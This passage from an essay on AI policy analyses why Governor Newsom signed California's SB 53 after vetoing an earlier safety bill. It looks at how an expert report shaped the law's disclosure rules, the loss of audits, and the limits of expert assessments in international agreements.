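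Newsom may also have wanted the report to help him justify a compromise. A governor who vetoes one safety bill and then signs another needs a reason other than pressure from either side, and a report by eminent researchers provides one. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Adam Billen, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, said the last amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and others. Billen thought they brought the bill closer to the report. The amendments extended some basic disclosure duties to smaller companies, but they also removed the audits.

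The law's scope fits this explanation. Newsom had objected in 2024 that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the vetoed bill and imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with high revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model could avoid them. If Newsom's main concern had been the science of thresholds, he would have had reason to veto this bill too. He could reply that a poorly chosen threshold does less harm in a law about disclosure than in one that restricts releases, and that the state will review the definitions every year. But the lighter burden on companies probably mattered more to him than the evidence about which models are dangerous.

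These explanations are compatible. The report probably made Newsom more likely to sign the law and shaped some of its rules on disclosure and incidents. It seems to have had much less influence on how strict the law was, since the strictest measure that legislators took from it was dropped within two months.

### One commissioner and many governments

The report was closely tied to the decision. The governor had requested it, the authors knew what he had rejected, and he would have found it awkward to ignore their advice. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had none of these advantages. But a commissioner can adopt the convenient parts of a report and still claim to have followed the experts. Bommasani and colleagues described their principles as a package, but they could not stop legislators from adopting only some of them. Assessors in this position could publish a comparison of their recommendations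 with the final bill before the governor signs it, so that voters can see what is missing.

Agreement between governments is harder because nobody has Newsom's role. He could commission the report, bargain over the bill and sign it into law. SB 53 became law despite eight senators' votes against it, and companies that dislike it must still comply, whereas a government that distrusts an assessment can stay out of a treaty.

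The qualities that made the report persuasive in Sacramento could also count against it abroad. The governor of California, home to many of the leading AI companies, chose its leaders from three institutions in California and Washington. After the public comments, the group added more about how good safety standards could strengthen American competitiveness. That probably reassured legislators who feared driving companies away, but an official in Beijing could read it as a sign that the authors were working for the American side.
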